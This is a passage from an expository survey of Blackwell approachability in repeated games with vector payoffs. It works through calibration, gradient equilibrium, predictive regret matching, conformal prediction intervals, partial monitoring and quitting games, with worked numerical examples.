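$$x(i)\left(y - \frac{i}{m}\right), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, m.$$

Apart from random error, the average of coordinate $i$ is the share of days with forecast $i/m$, times the difference between the frequency of rain on those days and $i/m$. The target set contains the vectors whose coordinates' absolute values sum to at most $\varepsilon/2$. If a forecaster says 30 percent on half of all days, it rains on 40 percent of those days, and the forecasts on the other days match the frequency of rain exactly, the total error is 0.05.

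The response condition holds because a forecaster who knows the probability of rain can announce the nearest allowed forecast, which is off by at most $\varepsilon/2$. So calibration is possible, but this argument gives no way to choose the forecasts, and the forecaster needs the half-space oracle for that.

The directions here are lists of weights $w(i)$ between $-1$ and 1. A positive weight usually means that it has rained too often on days with that forecast, and a negative weight that it has rained too rarely. The oracle works as follows:

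- If $w(0) \le 0$, forecast 0. If $w(m) \ge 0$, forecast 1.
- Otherwise the first weight is positive and the last is negative, so somewhere a positive weight $w(i)$ is followed by one that is zero or negative. Randomize between these two neighboring forecasts, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their weights. (If the second weight is zero, always use that forecast.)

For example, let $m = 10$, and suppose the weight is 0.6 for a forecast of 30 percent and $-0.3$ for 40 percent. The forecaster then says 30 percent with probability 1/3 and 40 percent with probability 2/3. The weighted payoff is $0.2(y - 0.3) - 0.2(y - 0.4) = 0.02$, whether or not it rains. In general, $y$ cancels in the same way, and the weighted payoff is never more than $\varepsilon/2$.

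A binary search finds the change of sign, using around ten comparisons when there are about 1,000 possible forecasts. Updating the weights by gradient descent is also fast, because at most two coordinates of each payoff are nonzero. Each round therefore takes time of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, whereas all earlier methods needed time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. After $T$ rounds, the calibration error beyond $\varepsilon/2$ is of order $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$.

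A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Perchet mentions that some researchers see this as a negative result, because an ignorant forecaster can pass the same test as an expert. But the forecasts can still be useful to someone who acts on them.

### From calibration back to approachability

Perchet shows that generalized forms of calibration also yield strategies for approaching convex sets. The basic idea is for the player to forecast the opponent's mixed action from a finite grid in each round, then play a reply that would put the expected payoff in the target if the forecast were right. The response condition guarantees that such a reply exists.

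The player uses the same reply in every round with the same forecast $y$. If there are many such rounds, calibration ensures that the opponent's actual frequencies in them are close to $y$, so the average payoff over those rounds is close to the target. The overall average payoff is a weighted average of these per-forecast averages, so it is also close to the target, because the target is convex. The player needs neither a projection nor a half-space oracle for the original game.

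Lee and colleagues caution that conversions through calibration can be inefficient. In this conversion, the grid's size is a problem. If the opponent has ten actions and the grid contains every mixed action whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are already 92,378 possible forecasts.

### Gradient equilibrium

In 2025, Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a goal for online optimization that does not involve regret. Suppose the player picks a vector $\theta_t$ in each round, and let $\nabla_t$ be the gradient of that round's loss at $\theta_t$. The sequence of decisions achieves gradient equilibrium if

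$$\left\| \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^T \nabla_t \right\| \to 0.$$

With the squared loss $(\theta - y)^2/2$, the gradient is the forecast error $\theta - y$, so gradient equilibrium means that the errors average to zero. With a different loss, it means that the outcome falls below the forecast a chosen share of the time, such as 90 percent.

Gradient descent with a constant step size $\eta$ is the standard method. Each step subtracts $\eta \nabla_t$, so the gradients up to round $T$ add up to $(\theta_1 - \theta_{T+1})/\eta$. Their average goes to zero if $\|\theta_{T+1}\|$ grows more slowly than $T$. With the squared loss and $\eta = 1$, each new forecast equals the last outcome, which is the copying rule from the matching game.

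This example also shows that gradient equilibrium does not imply low regret. If the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0 and the player starts with 0, every forecast is wrong by 1. The errors cancel, but the loss is 1/2 in each round, and always forecasting 1/2 would have reduced it to 1/8. Low regret does not imply gradient equilibrium either. With the loss $|\theta|$ and the decisions $\theta_t = 1/t$, the average loss goes to zero, which is the best possible, but the gradient is 1 in every round.

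Although the two goals are different, Lee and colleagues prove that an algorithm for gradient equilibrium can solve approachability problems, and vice versa. To reduce gradient equilibrium to approachability, they treat $-\nabla_t$ as the vector payoff and the origin as the target. They assume that the gradients are bounded and that, beyond some distance $h$ from the origin, moving straight outward never lowers the loss to first order. The player can then keep the payoff in the half-space with direction $u$ by choosing a decision at distance $h$ or more in that direction.

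The player may not know $h$, but can choose decisions at distance $2^t$ in round $t$. If $h = 1{,}000$, the player makes a mistake in at most ten rounds. Lee and colleagues show that $m$ such mistakes multiply the bound for Blackwell's strategy by at most $\sqrt{1 + 2m}$, or about 4.6 here. The goal may be impossible without some condition on the losses, since a linear loss that never changes has the same gradient everywhere.

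The other direction covers every approachable convex target, not just the origin. We can assume the target is a cone $C$, since other targets can be turned into cones as before. A gradient-equilibrium algorithm proposes a vector $q_t$, which can be any vector. The player projects $q_t$ to a vector $w_t$ in the cone of directions $w$ with $w \cdot z \le 0$ for all $z$ in $C$, then plays the half-space oracle's action for $w_t$. After observing the payoff $g_t$, the player gives the algorithm $-g_t + n_t$ as the gradient, where $n_t$ points from $w_t$ to $q_t$ and is twice as long as $g_t$, or is zero if $q_t = w_t$.

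The correction $n_t$ always lies in $C$, by the geometry of the projection. If the average of the reported vectors goes to zero, the average payoff gets arbitrarily close to the average of the corrections, which is in $C$ because $C$ is convex. This conversion therefore finds a point in the target near the average payoff, whereas Abernethy and colleagues' conversion shows that no direction separates the average payoff from the target by much. This conversion also yields no-regret algorithms that work without tuning the step size or knowing the number of rounds or the size of the losses in advance.

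"Equilibrium" means something different here than in game theory. A Nash equilibrium depends on what both players want, whereas gradient equilibrium depends only on one player's decisions and the losses that player incurs, so the opponent need not have any goal. It resembles a balance of forces, in which pushes in opposite directions cancel over time. A player in gradient equilibrium may still have a good reason to change strategy, as the forecaster with alternating outcomes does.

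### Predicting the next payoff

Regret matching and its faster variant, regret matching plus, also come from using standard optimization algorithms to choose directions. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) derives both by letting the algorithm choose any vector with nonnegative coordinates, whatever its length. Follow the regularized leader, which adds up all past losses, produces regret matching. Online mirror descent, which takes a step from its current point and returns to the allowed set after each round, produces regret matching plus. Both algorithms have a step size, but here it changes only the length of the chosen vector, not the half-space it defines, so neither form of regret matching needs tuning.

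Regret matching plus resets negative regret totals to zero after every round. Suppose an action has a total regret of $-50$ and then starts to earn 1 more per round than the player does. A player using regret matching ignores the action for the next 50 rounds, while a player using regret matching plus starts using it after one round.

The same derivation allows the player to use predictions. Before each round, the player adds a guess of the next regret vector to the totals and then plays in proportion to the positive results. If $r_t$ is the actual regret vector and $\hat r_t$ the guess, the total regret is at most

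$$\sqrt{2 \sum_{t=1}^T \| r_t - \hat r_t \|^2}.$$

If the squared errors never add up to more than 50, the total regret never exceeds 10, so the average regret shrinks like $1/T$. A bad guess can increase the bound, but the method still works. Farina and colleagues guess that the next losses will equal the last ones.

They tested this on 18 two-player zero-sum games with hidden information or several moves. Counterfactual regret minimization, the usual method for such games, runs a separate regret-minimizing rule at each decision point, and the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. They measured how far the strategies were from equilibrium after the same number of iterations, since the prediction adds almost no computation.

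In Battleship and a pursuit-evasion game, the predictive method led its rivals by three to six orders of magnitude after 500 iterations and by about ten orders after 2,000. It led by half an order to one order of magnitude in the card game Goofspiel, and did about as well as the best rival in Liar's Dice. It was also fastest in Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, but an older method that discounts early iterations was faster in Leduc poker and in an endgame from a match between the program Libratus and professional players. The quality of the guesses explains much of this pattern. Their average error was around $10^{-5}$ in Goofspiel and $10^{-3}$ in the poker endgame.

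Farina and colleagues concluded in 2020 that their method was the fastest known for games other than poker. They compared it with three earlier methods, so the ranking does not cover methods developed since.

### Approaching several sets at once

A player may have several targets, each with its own payoff function, but only one action per round. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, ask when the player can approach all the targets together. Being able to approach each target by itself is not enough, as the midpoint of the matching game showed. Suppose the player has two actions, the first payoff is the probability of the first action and the second payoff is the probability of the second. The player can bring either average payoff to zero, but not both, because the two always add up to 1.

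Hu and colleagues give a sufficient condition. For any choice of one half-space containing each target, and any nonnegative weights that add up to 1, the player must have a mixed action that satisfies the half-spaces on weighted average, whatever the opponent does. In the example, equal weights give an average of 1/2 for every mixed action, so the condition fails.

When the condition holds, a separate no-regret algorithm picks a direction for each target. Another algorithm weights the targets, using the exponential weights from the worst-coordinate bound, and gives more weight to those the player is currently missing. The player then uses the mixed action that the condition provides. With $m$ targets and scalar payoffs of size at most $L$, combining the targets adds an error of at most $L\sqrt{2 (\log m)/T}$. For 100 targets, 10,000 rounds and $L = 1$, this is about 0.03.

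Keeping the payoffs separate, rather than joining them into one long vector and approaching a single target, lets the player use a specialized algorithm for each one. Hu and colleagues do this for omniprediction. An omnipredictor makes forecasts that serve many users, such as a farmer and an airline who lose different amounts from unexpected rain. Each user chooses the best action for the forecast and should do nearly as well as if they had used the best rule from a given class for their own losses.

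To achieve this, it is enough for the forecasts to be calibrated and for their errors to be nearly uncorrelated with certain functions of the available data. Each condition corresponds to a target set, and both payoffs depend on the difference between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities could make both expected errors zero with the same forecast. Hu and colleagues combine this fact with the minimax theorem to obtain the mixed action they need.

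With $k$ outcomes and an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, the method needs on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{k+1}$ examples, ignoring smaller factors. For three outcomes and an error of 0.1, that is $10^4$, compared with $10^{14}$ for an earlier general method. The number still grows exponentially with $k$, as it must for any method that relies on calibration in this way.

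## Targets that are out of reach or unknown

Most of the targets so far have been approachable. But a law or a budget may set limits that the player cannot guarantee to meet, and a player who doesn't know the payoff table cannot tell whether a target is approachable.

### The smallest distance the player can guarantee

If a closed convex target $S$ fails the response condition, the smallest distance from $S$ that the player can guarantee in the long run follows from the earlier formula for convex costs:

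$$\delta = \max_y \min_x \mathrm{dist}(g(x, y), S).$$

The enlarged set of all points within $\delta$ of $S$ is therefore approachable, and the player doesn't need to know $\delta$ to approach it. Perchet shows in his survey that Blackwell's strategy for $S$ is enough. If the average payoff is outside the enlarged set, its nearest point there lies on the straight line to its nearest point in $S$. The direction to both points is the same, so the player solves the same scalar game for either target. The expected distance from $S$ then exceeds $\delta$ by at most order $1/\sqrt n$. The player thus avoids having to compute $\delta$, which is useful because even deciding whether it is zero is NP-hard.

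In the matching game, the opponent can hold the second coordinate at 0 or at 1, so $\delta = 1/2$ for the midpoint $(1/2, 1/2)$. The points within 1/2 of the midpoint form a disc that just touches the bottom and top edges of the square. Blackwell's strategy chooses $x = 0$ if the player's average is above 1/2 and $x = 1$ if it is below, which brings the first coordinate to 1/2. The remaining distance depends only on how far the opponent's average is from 1/2, so it goes to zero if the opponent alternates between 0 and 1.

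Blackwell's strategy does not always benefit from a harmless opponent in this way. Suppose the payoff is a cost and the target is 0. A safe action always costs 1, and a risky one costs 0 or 2, as the opponent chooses. Here $\delta = 1$. Once the average cost is above 0, Blackwell's strategy always picks the safe action, because its worst-case cost is lowest. The average cost goes to 1 even if the opponent would have chosen 0 every time.

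### Opponents who are not hostile

Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin proposed opportunistic approachability in 2014. The player starts with an approachable target and aims to do better than reach it if the opponent turns out to use only some of the available mixed actions. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2025) restates the theory and simplifies its proof.

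Let $Q$ be a convex set of mixed actions of the opponent, and let $y_t$ be the mixed action in round $t$. The opponent's play is $Q$-restricted if

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{dist}(y_t, Q) \to 0.$$

The opponent may leave $Q$ now and then, as long as this does not affect the long-run average. Every opponent is restricted to the set of all mixed actions, so the definition covers every opponent.

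The player chooses a response function $x^*$ in advance, which gives a reply $x^*(y)$ to every $y$ with the payoff $g(x^*(y), y)$ in the target. In each round, the player makes a calibrated forecast of the opponent's mixed action and plays the reply to it. Over the rounds with the same forecast, the opponent's average mixed action is close to that forecast. It is also close to $Q$, because $Q$ is convex. So nearly all the forecasts end up near $Q$, although the player never learns what $Q$ is. The average payoff converges to the smallest closed convex set that contains the payoffs $g(x^*(y), y)$ for $y$ in $Q$. (If these payoffs jump at the edge of $Q$, the set must also include the limits of payoffs from just outside.)

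In the cost example, let $q$ be the probability that the opponent makes the risky action cost 2. The best reply is the risky action if $q$ is below 1/2 and the safe one otherwise, which gives an expected cost of $\min(2q, 1)$. If $q$ never exceeds 0.2, the long-run average cost is at most 0.4. A fully hostile opponent can raise the average to 1 but no higher.

Requiring $Q$ to be convex limits what the player can exploit. Suppose the risky action has a loss of 0 in odd rounds and 2 in even rounds. The smallest convex $Q$ that contains both of the opponent's choices is the set of all mixed actions, so the theorem guarantees no average loss below 1. Forecasting $q = 1/2$ in every round is perfectly calibrated, and either reply then gives an average loss of 1. A player who noticed the pattern would have an average loss of only 1/2.

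Calibration is also slow. When the opponent has $m$ possible actions, the error shrinks at a rate of $T^{-1/(1+m)}$. For $m = 10$ and 10,000 rounds, this factor is about 0.43. Principato and Stoltz report that Marinov and colleagues found a method in 2026 that avoids calibration and has a rate of $T^{-1/3}$, or $T^{-1/4}$ if the method must be computationally efficient. For 10,000 rounds, these factors are about 0.05 and 0.1.

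### Coverage and length of prediction intervals

Principato and Stoltz apply opportunistic approachability to conformal prediction, a method for putting intervals around forecasts. Suppose a utility forecasts electricity demand and wants its intervals to contain the actual demand at least 75 percent of the time. Its nine earlier forecasts had errors of 1, 2, ..., 9, and it knows that every error is below 18. If the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the ten, an interval of $\pm 8$ around the forecast contains the actual demand 80 percent of the time, while $\pm 7$ does so only 70 percent of the time. The utility therefore uses $\pm 8$, which has length 16.

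This reasoning requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. That may not hold if demand changes over time. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive rule for such cases. Its intervals tend to widen after a miss and narrow after a success, and its coverage converges to the desired level for every sequence of outcomes. But coverage alone is a weak requirement, because the utility could meet it by using the longest interval, $\pm 18$, in a random 75 percent of rounds and an empty one in the rest.

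To include length, Principato and Stoltz treat the problem as a game with two payoffs per round. The first is 1 if the interval misses the outcome and 0 otherwise, and the second is the interval's length. The target is the set of pairs with a miss rate of at most 0.25 and an average length of at most some limit $\ell$.

Against a hostile opponent, the random-interval strategy is the best possible. Its intervals have an average length of $0.75 \times 36 = 27$. If every error is between 9 and 18, only the longest interval contains the outcome, so the utility must use it at least 75 percent of the time. So no target with $\ell < 27$ is approachable.

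The opportunistic strategy forecasts how the next error will rank among the old ones, then picks the shortest interval that would be reliable enough if the forecast were right. Its coverage holds against every opponent. If the errors are exchangeable, the average length also converges to 16. Principato and Stoltz know of no earlier strategy with both properties. By contrast, Margaux Zaffran and colleagues had found, under a simplifying assumption, that on exchangeable data the rule of Gibbs and Candès produces intervals that are longer than necessary by an amount proportional to its step size.

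The strategy also tolerates small departures from exchangeability if it moves to the next longer interval. In the example, the average length is then at most 18. The sum of the changes in the ranks' probabilities must be smaller than 1 divided by the number of ranks. With nine old errors the limit is 0.1, and with 999 it is 0.001. With more data, the next interval is only slightly longer, but the guarantee covers less drift. Calibration is also slower, because every rank is a possible action of the opponent.

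### Judging the result in hindsight

The player in these examples knows the payoff table. Mannor and colleagues study unknown games, which may not have a table. In each round, the opponent assigns a vector payoff to every action, and the player sees these payoffs only after acting. A player who doesn't know what the opponent can do cannot compute $\delta$ or solve Blackwell's scalar games.

Such a player could judge the result in hindsight, as with regret. Let $\bar m(a)$ be the average payoff that action $a$ would have given over the whole game. The best fixed mixed action would have ended at a distance of

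$$\varphi^*(\bar m) = \min_x \mathrm{dist}\Big(\sum_a x(a)\, \bar m(a),\; S\Big)$$

from the target. The player would like to get about as close as this, but Mannor and colleagues prove that no strategy can do so in general. One of their games has two actions and scalar payoffs between $-1$ and 1, with the number 0 as the target. The following sequence shows the difficulty:

| Rounds | First action | Second action |
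|---|---|---|
| First $N$ | 1 | 0 |
| Next $N$ | −1 | −1 |
| Average over all $2N$ | 0 | −1/2 |

After $N$ rounds, always playing the second action would have given exactly 0, so the player's average must also be near 0. The next $N$ payoffs are all $-1$, so the player ends with an average near $-1/2$, although always playing the first action would have given 0. The best distance in hindsight is zero at both times, but a different fixed action achieves it each time, and the player's average cannot change fast enough to keep up. Since the opponent can make $N$ arbitrarily large, a longer game doesn't help.

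Shie Mannor, John Tsitsiklis and Jia Yuan Yu had found the same obstacle in 2009 for a player who wants high rewards while keeping an average cost within a limit. Suppose one action always earns 1, but costs 1 in each of the first $N$ rounds and $-1$ in each of the next $N$. The other action earns and costs nothing, and the average cost may not exceed 0. To meet the limit after $N$ rounds, the player must use the second action in almost all of them, so the average reward after $2N$ rounds is at most about 1/2. In hindsight, the first action alone would have earned 1 per round and met the limit by the end.

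A common way to relax the goal is to consider every way the opponent could divide the game into phases while keeping the overall average at $\bar m$. For each division, we average the best distances in its phases, and the largest such average is the relaxed goal. The player can always achieve this goal, but it may be far too easy. In the game with target 0, suppose both actions average 0. The opponent could have given both actions a payoff of 1 in half the rounds and $-1$ in the other half. The best distance in each phase is then 1, so the relaxed goal is 1, which every strategy meets.

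This goal ignores the fact that payoffs from different phases can cancel. Mannor and colleagues therefore average the payoffs first and measure the distance afterwards. The player chooses a response function $\Psi$, which assigns a mixed action to every list $m$ of payoffs. Write $\Psi(m) \cdot m$ for the resulting payoff. The new goal is

$$\varphi^\Psi(\bar m) = \sup \mathrm{dist}\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\, \Psi(m_i) \cdot m_i,\; S\Big),$$

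where the supremum is over all divisions of the game into phases with shares $\lambda_i$ and averages $m_i$ that combine to $\bar m$.

If $\Psi$ picks the best mixed action for each phase, the goal in the example falls from 1 to 1/3. The worst division has three equal phases, with payoffs $(1, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$ for the two actions, and the best replies give 1, 0 and 0. If $\Psi$ instead mixes the two actions equally in every phase, the payoffs are 1, $-1/2$ and $-1/2$, and the goal falls to 0. So the best reply to each phase doesn't always give the best overall goal. Mannor and colleagues leave open which response function is best in general.

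For any $\Psi$, the player can achieve the goal by playing in blocks of 1, 2, 3, ... rounds. Before each block, the player compares the total payoff so far with the total that $\Psi$'s replies to the averages of the earlier blocks would have given. The player uses the gap between the two totals as a fixed direction for the whole block, while a no-regret algorithm picks actions that reduce the gap. The player doesn't need to compute a projection or know which payoffs are possible.

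However, the error shrinks only like $T^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.01 for $1/\sqrt T$. The blocks have to be long enough for the no-regret algorithm to learn something, because no player can match the best reply to each round. Mannor and colleagues note that a faster strategy must exist, since every approachable set contains a B-set, but the existence proof doesn't construct it.

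### When the opponent's actions are hidden

Blackwell's strategy requires the player to see at least the vector payoffs. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (Perchet, 2011) considers a player who sees only a random signal after each round, not the payoffs or the opponent's actions. This player cannot distinguish two mixed actions of the opponent if they produce the same signal probabilities for every action the player might take.

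This changes the response condition so that, for every $y$, the player needs one reply that puts the expected payoff in the target against both $y$ and every mixed action that looks the same as $y$. Perchet proves that a closed convex set is approachable exactly when it meets this condition. The condition reduces to the ordinary response condition if the signals reveal everything. If they reveal nothing, a single $x$ must put the expected payoff in the target against every $y$, as in Katz's model without information.

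The convex theorem then no longer holds in full. Perchet's example has the following payoffs and no signals at all. The player picks the row, and the target is the interval from 0 to 1/2:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 0 |

If $x$ is the probability of Top and $y$ the probability of Left, the expected payoff is $x - y$. A player who sees the opponent's actions can bring the average to 0 by copying them, as in the matching game. Without signals, the expected share of rounds in which the player chooses Top cannot depend on the opponent. If this share is below 3/4, an opponent who always plays Left brings the expected average below $-1/4$. If it is 3/4 or more, an opponent who always plays Right brings the expected average to at least 3/4. Either way, the expected average is at least 1/4 away from the interval, so the interval is not approachable.

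The opponent cannot exclude the interval either. The player can alternate between long blocks of Top and Bottom, each far longer than all the earlier blocks together. Top's payoff is never below 0 and Bottom's is never above 0, so the average is at least about 0 after each block of Top and at most about 0 after each block of Bottom. Because the average moves in tiny steps, it must pass close to 0 in between, so the player reaches the target repeatedly without knowing when.

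The half-space condition holds in this game because always playing Top keeps the average at 0 or above, and always playing Bottom keeps it at 0 or below. With full information, the player would switch between the two actions depending on where the average is, but here the player cannot tell which one is needed.

The interval is neither weakly approachable nor weakly excludable, so knowing the length of the game doesn't guarantee one or the other, whereas under Vieille's theorem it does. The interval is not weakly approachable because the argument with the share of Top works for every fixed length. It is not weakly excludable because, in a game of $2n$ rounds, the player can choose Top for $n$ rounds, which gives an unknown average $a$ between 0 and 1, and then guess $a$ to within a small error. In the remaining rounds, the player chooses Bottom with the guessed probability. If the guess is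 right, the second half averages between about $-a$ and $1 - a$, so the whole game averages between about 0 and 1/2. The guess is right with a fixed positive probability, however long the game is, so the opponent cannot keep the final average away from the interval with near certainty.

### When a single move can end the game

Approachability depends on later rounds making up for earlier ones. In a clinical trial of two treatments, doctors may eventually have to choose one for all remaining patients, and later rounds cannot make up for a wrong choice. In *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games*, Flesch, Laraki and Perchet (2016) model this with quitting actions. After a player uses one, both players must repeat their current actions forever.

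Flesch and colleagues require only the expected average payoff to get close to the target, which is easier than requiring the actual average to do so. For example, if a player has two quitting actions, which pay $-1$ and 1, choosing between them with a fair coin in the first round gives an expected average of 0, although the actual average will always be $-1$ or 1.

Even this easier goal can be impossible. An example is the table above, now with the opponent's actions visible and the number 0 as the target. If all four actions are quitting actions, each side chooses only once, and the expected payoff is $x - y$. This is the single-round matching game again, where the player can match any given $y$ but no single $x$ matches every $y$. The response condition holds, but without repetition the target is neither approachable nor excludable.

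If only Top ends the game, the player can wait with Bottom and watch the opponent. This is enough if the player knows how many rounds remain. With 1,000 rounds left, quitting with probability 1/1,000 against Right adds about 1 to the expected total, which offsets one round of Bottom against Left. The player can balance the two by making the probability of quitting roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds left. Flesch and colleagues prove that whenever only the player can quit, a convex set is weakly approachable exactly when it satisfies the ordinary response condition.

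In a game of unlimited length, however, no strategy brings the expected average to 0 and keeps it there. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin between Left and Right in every round. Quitting then gives 1/2 on average and waiting gives $-1/2$, so the player must eventually quit with a total probability of about 1/2. Once that probability is nearly reached, the opponent switches to Right permanently. The quitting so far contributes about $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$ to the expected long-run average, and the player cannot bring the average below that, because waiting now gives 0 and quitting gives 1. Weak and ordinary approachability therefore differ here even for a convex target, which cannot happen in Blackwell's original games.

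The opponent may also be the one who can quit. In the matching game, such an opponent could defeat a player who copies by playing 0 for a while, then switching to 1 and freezing the game at $(0, 1)$. To approach a convex set in an unlimited game of this kind, the player needs a reply to each nonquitting mixed action that puts the expected payoff in the target. The same reply must also keep the expected payoff in the target against every quitting action, because the game could end in any round. Flesch and colleagues leave open whether every convex set is weakly approachable or weakly excludable when only the opponent can quit.

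The player can do more if the goal bounds the average payoff only from above or only from below. In the game where only Top quits, quitting at once guarantees an average of at least 0, and never quitting guarantees an average of at most 0. The player cannot guarantee both at once, but a player who wants a high payoff needs only the first guarantee.

*Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games* (Kwon, Wan and Ziliotto, 2023) uses approachability to construct nearly optimal strategies for absorbing games. These are zero-sum games with a single number as payoff, in which play can move once, irreversibly, to a new state. Elon Kohlberg had already proved that in finite games of this type, a single strategy can be nearly optimal for every sufficiently long game. The new construction gives the player an artificial vector payoff with two coordinates, one that measures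 the payoffs in each round and one that measures the danger of ending up in a bad state.

These two coordinates need different treatment, because a bad payoff affects one round and a bad state affects all the later ones. Kwon and colleagues therefore let the way of measuring distance change over time. Each coordinate $i$ has a positive weight $\mu_t^{(i)}$ in round $t$, and the length of a vector payoff $r_t$ is

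$$\|r_t\|_{(t)} = \sqrt{\sum_i \big(\mu_t^{(i)} r_t^{(i)}\big)^2}.$$

If the target is the set of vectors with no positive coordinate and the weights never increase, Blackwell's strategy with these distances keeps the average of coordinate $i$ after $T$ rounds at or below

$$\frac{\sqrt{L_T}}{T \mu_T^{(i)}}, \quad \text{where } L_T = \|r_1\|_{(1)}^2 + \dots + \|r_T\|_{(T)}^2.$$

The bound is tighter for a coordinate whose weight stays high, so the player can make one coordinate's average converge faster than the other's. The proof follows Blackwell's, except that the old gap is measured with the new weights. If the weights never increase, this change of weights cannot make the gap larger.
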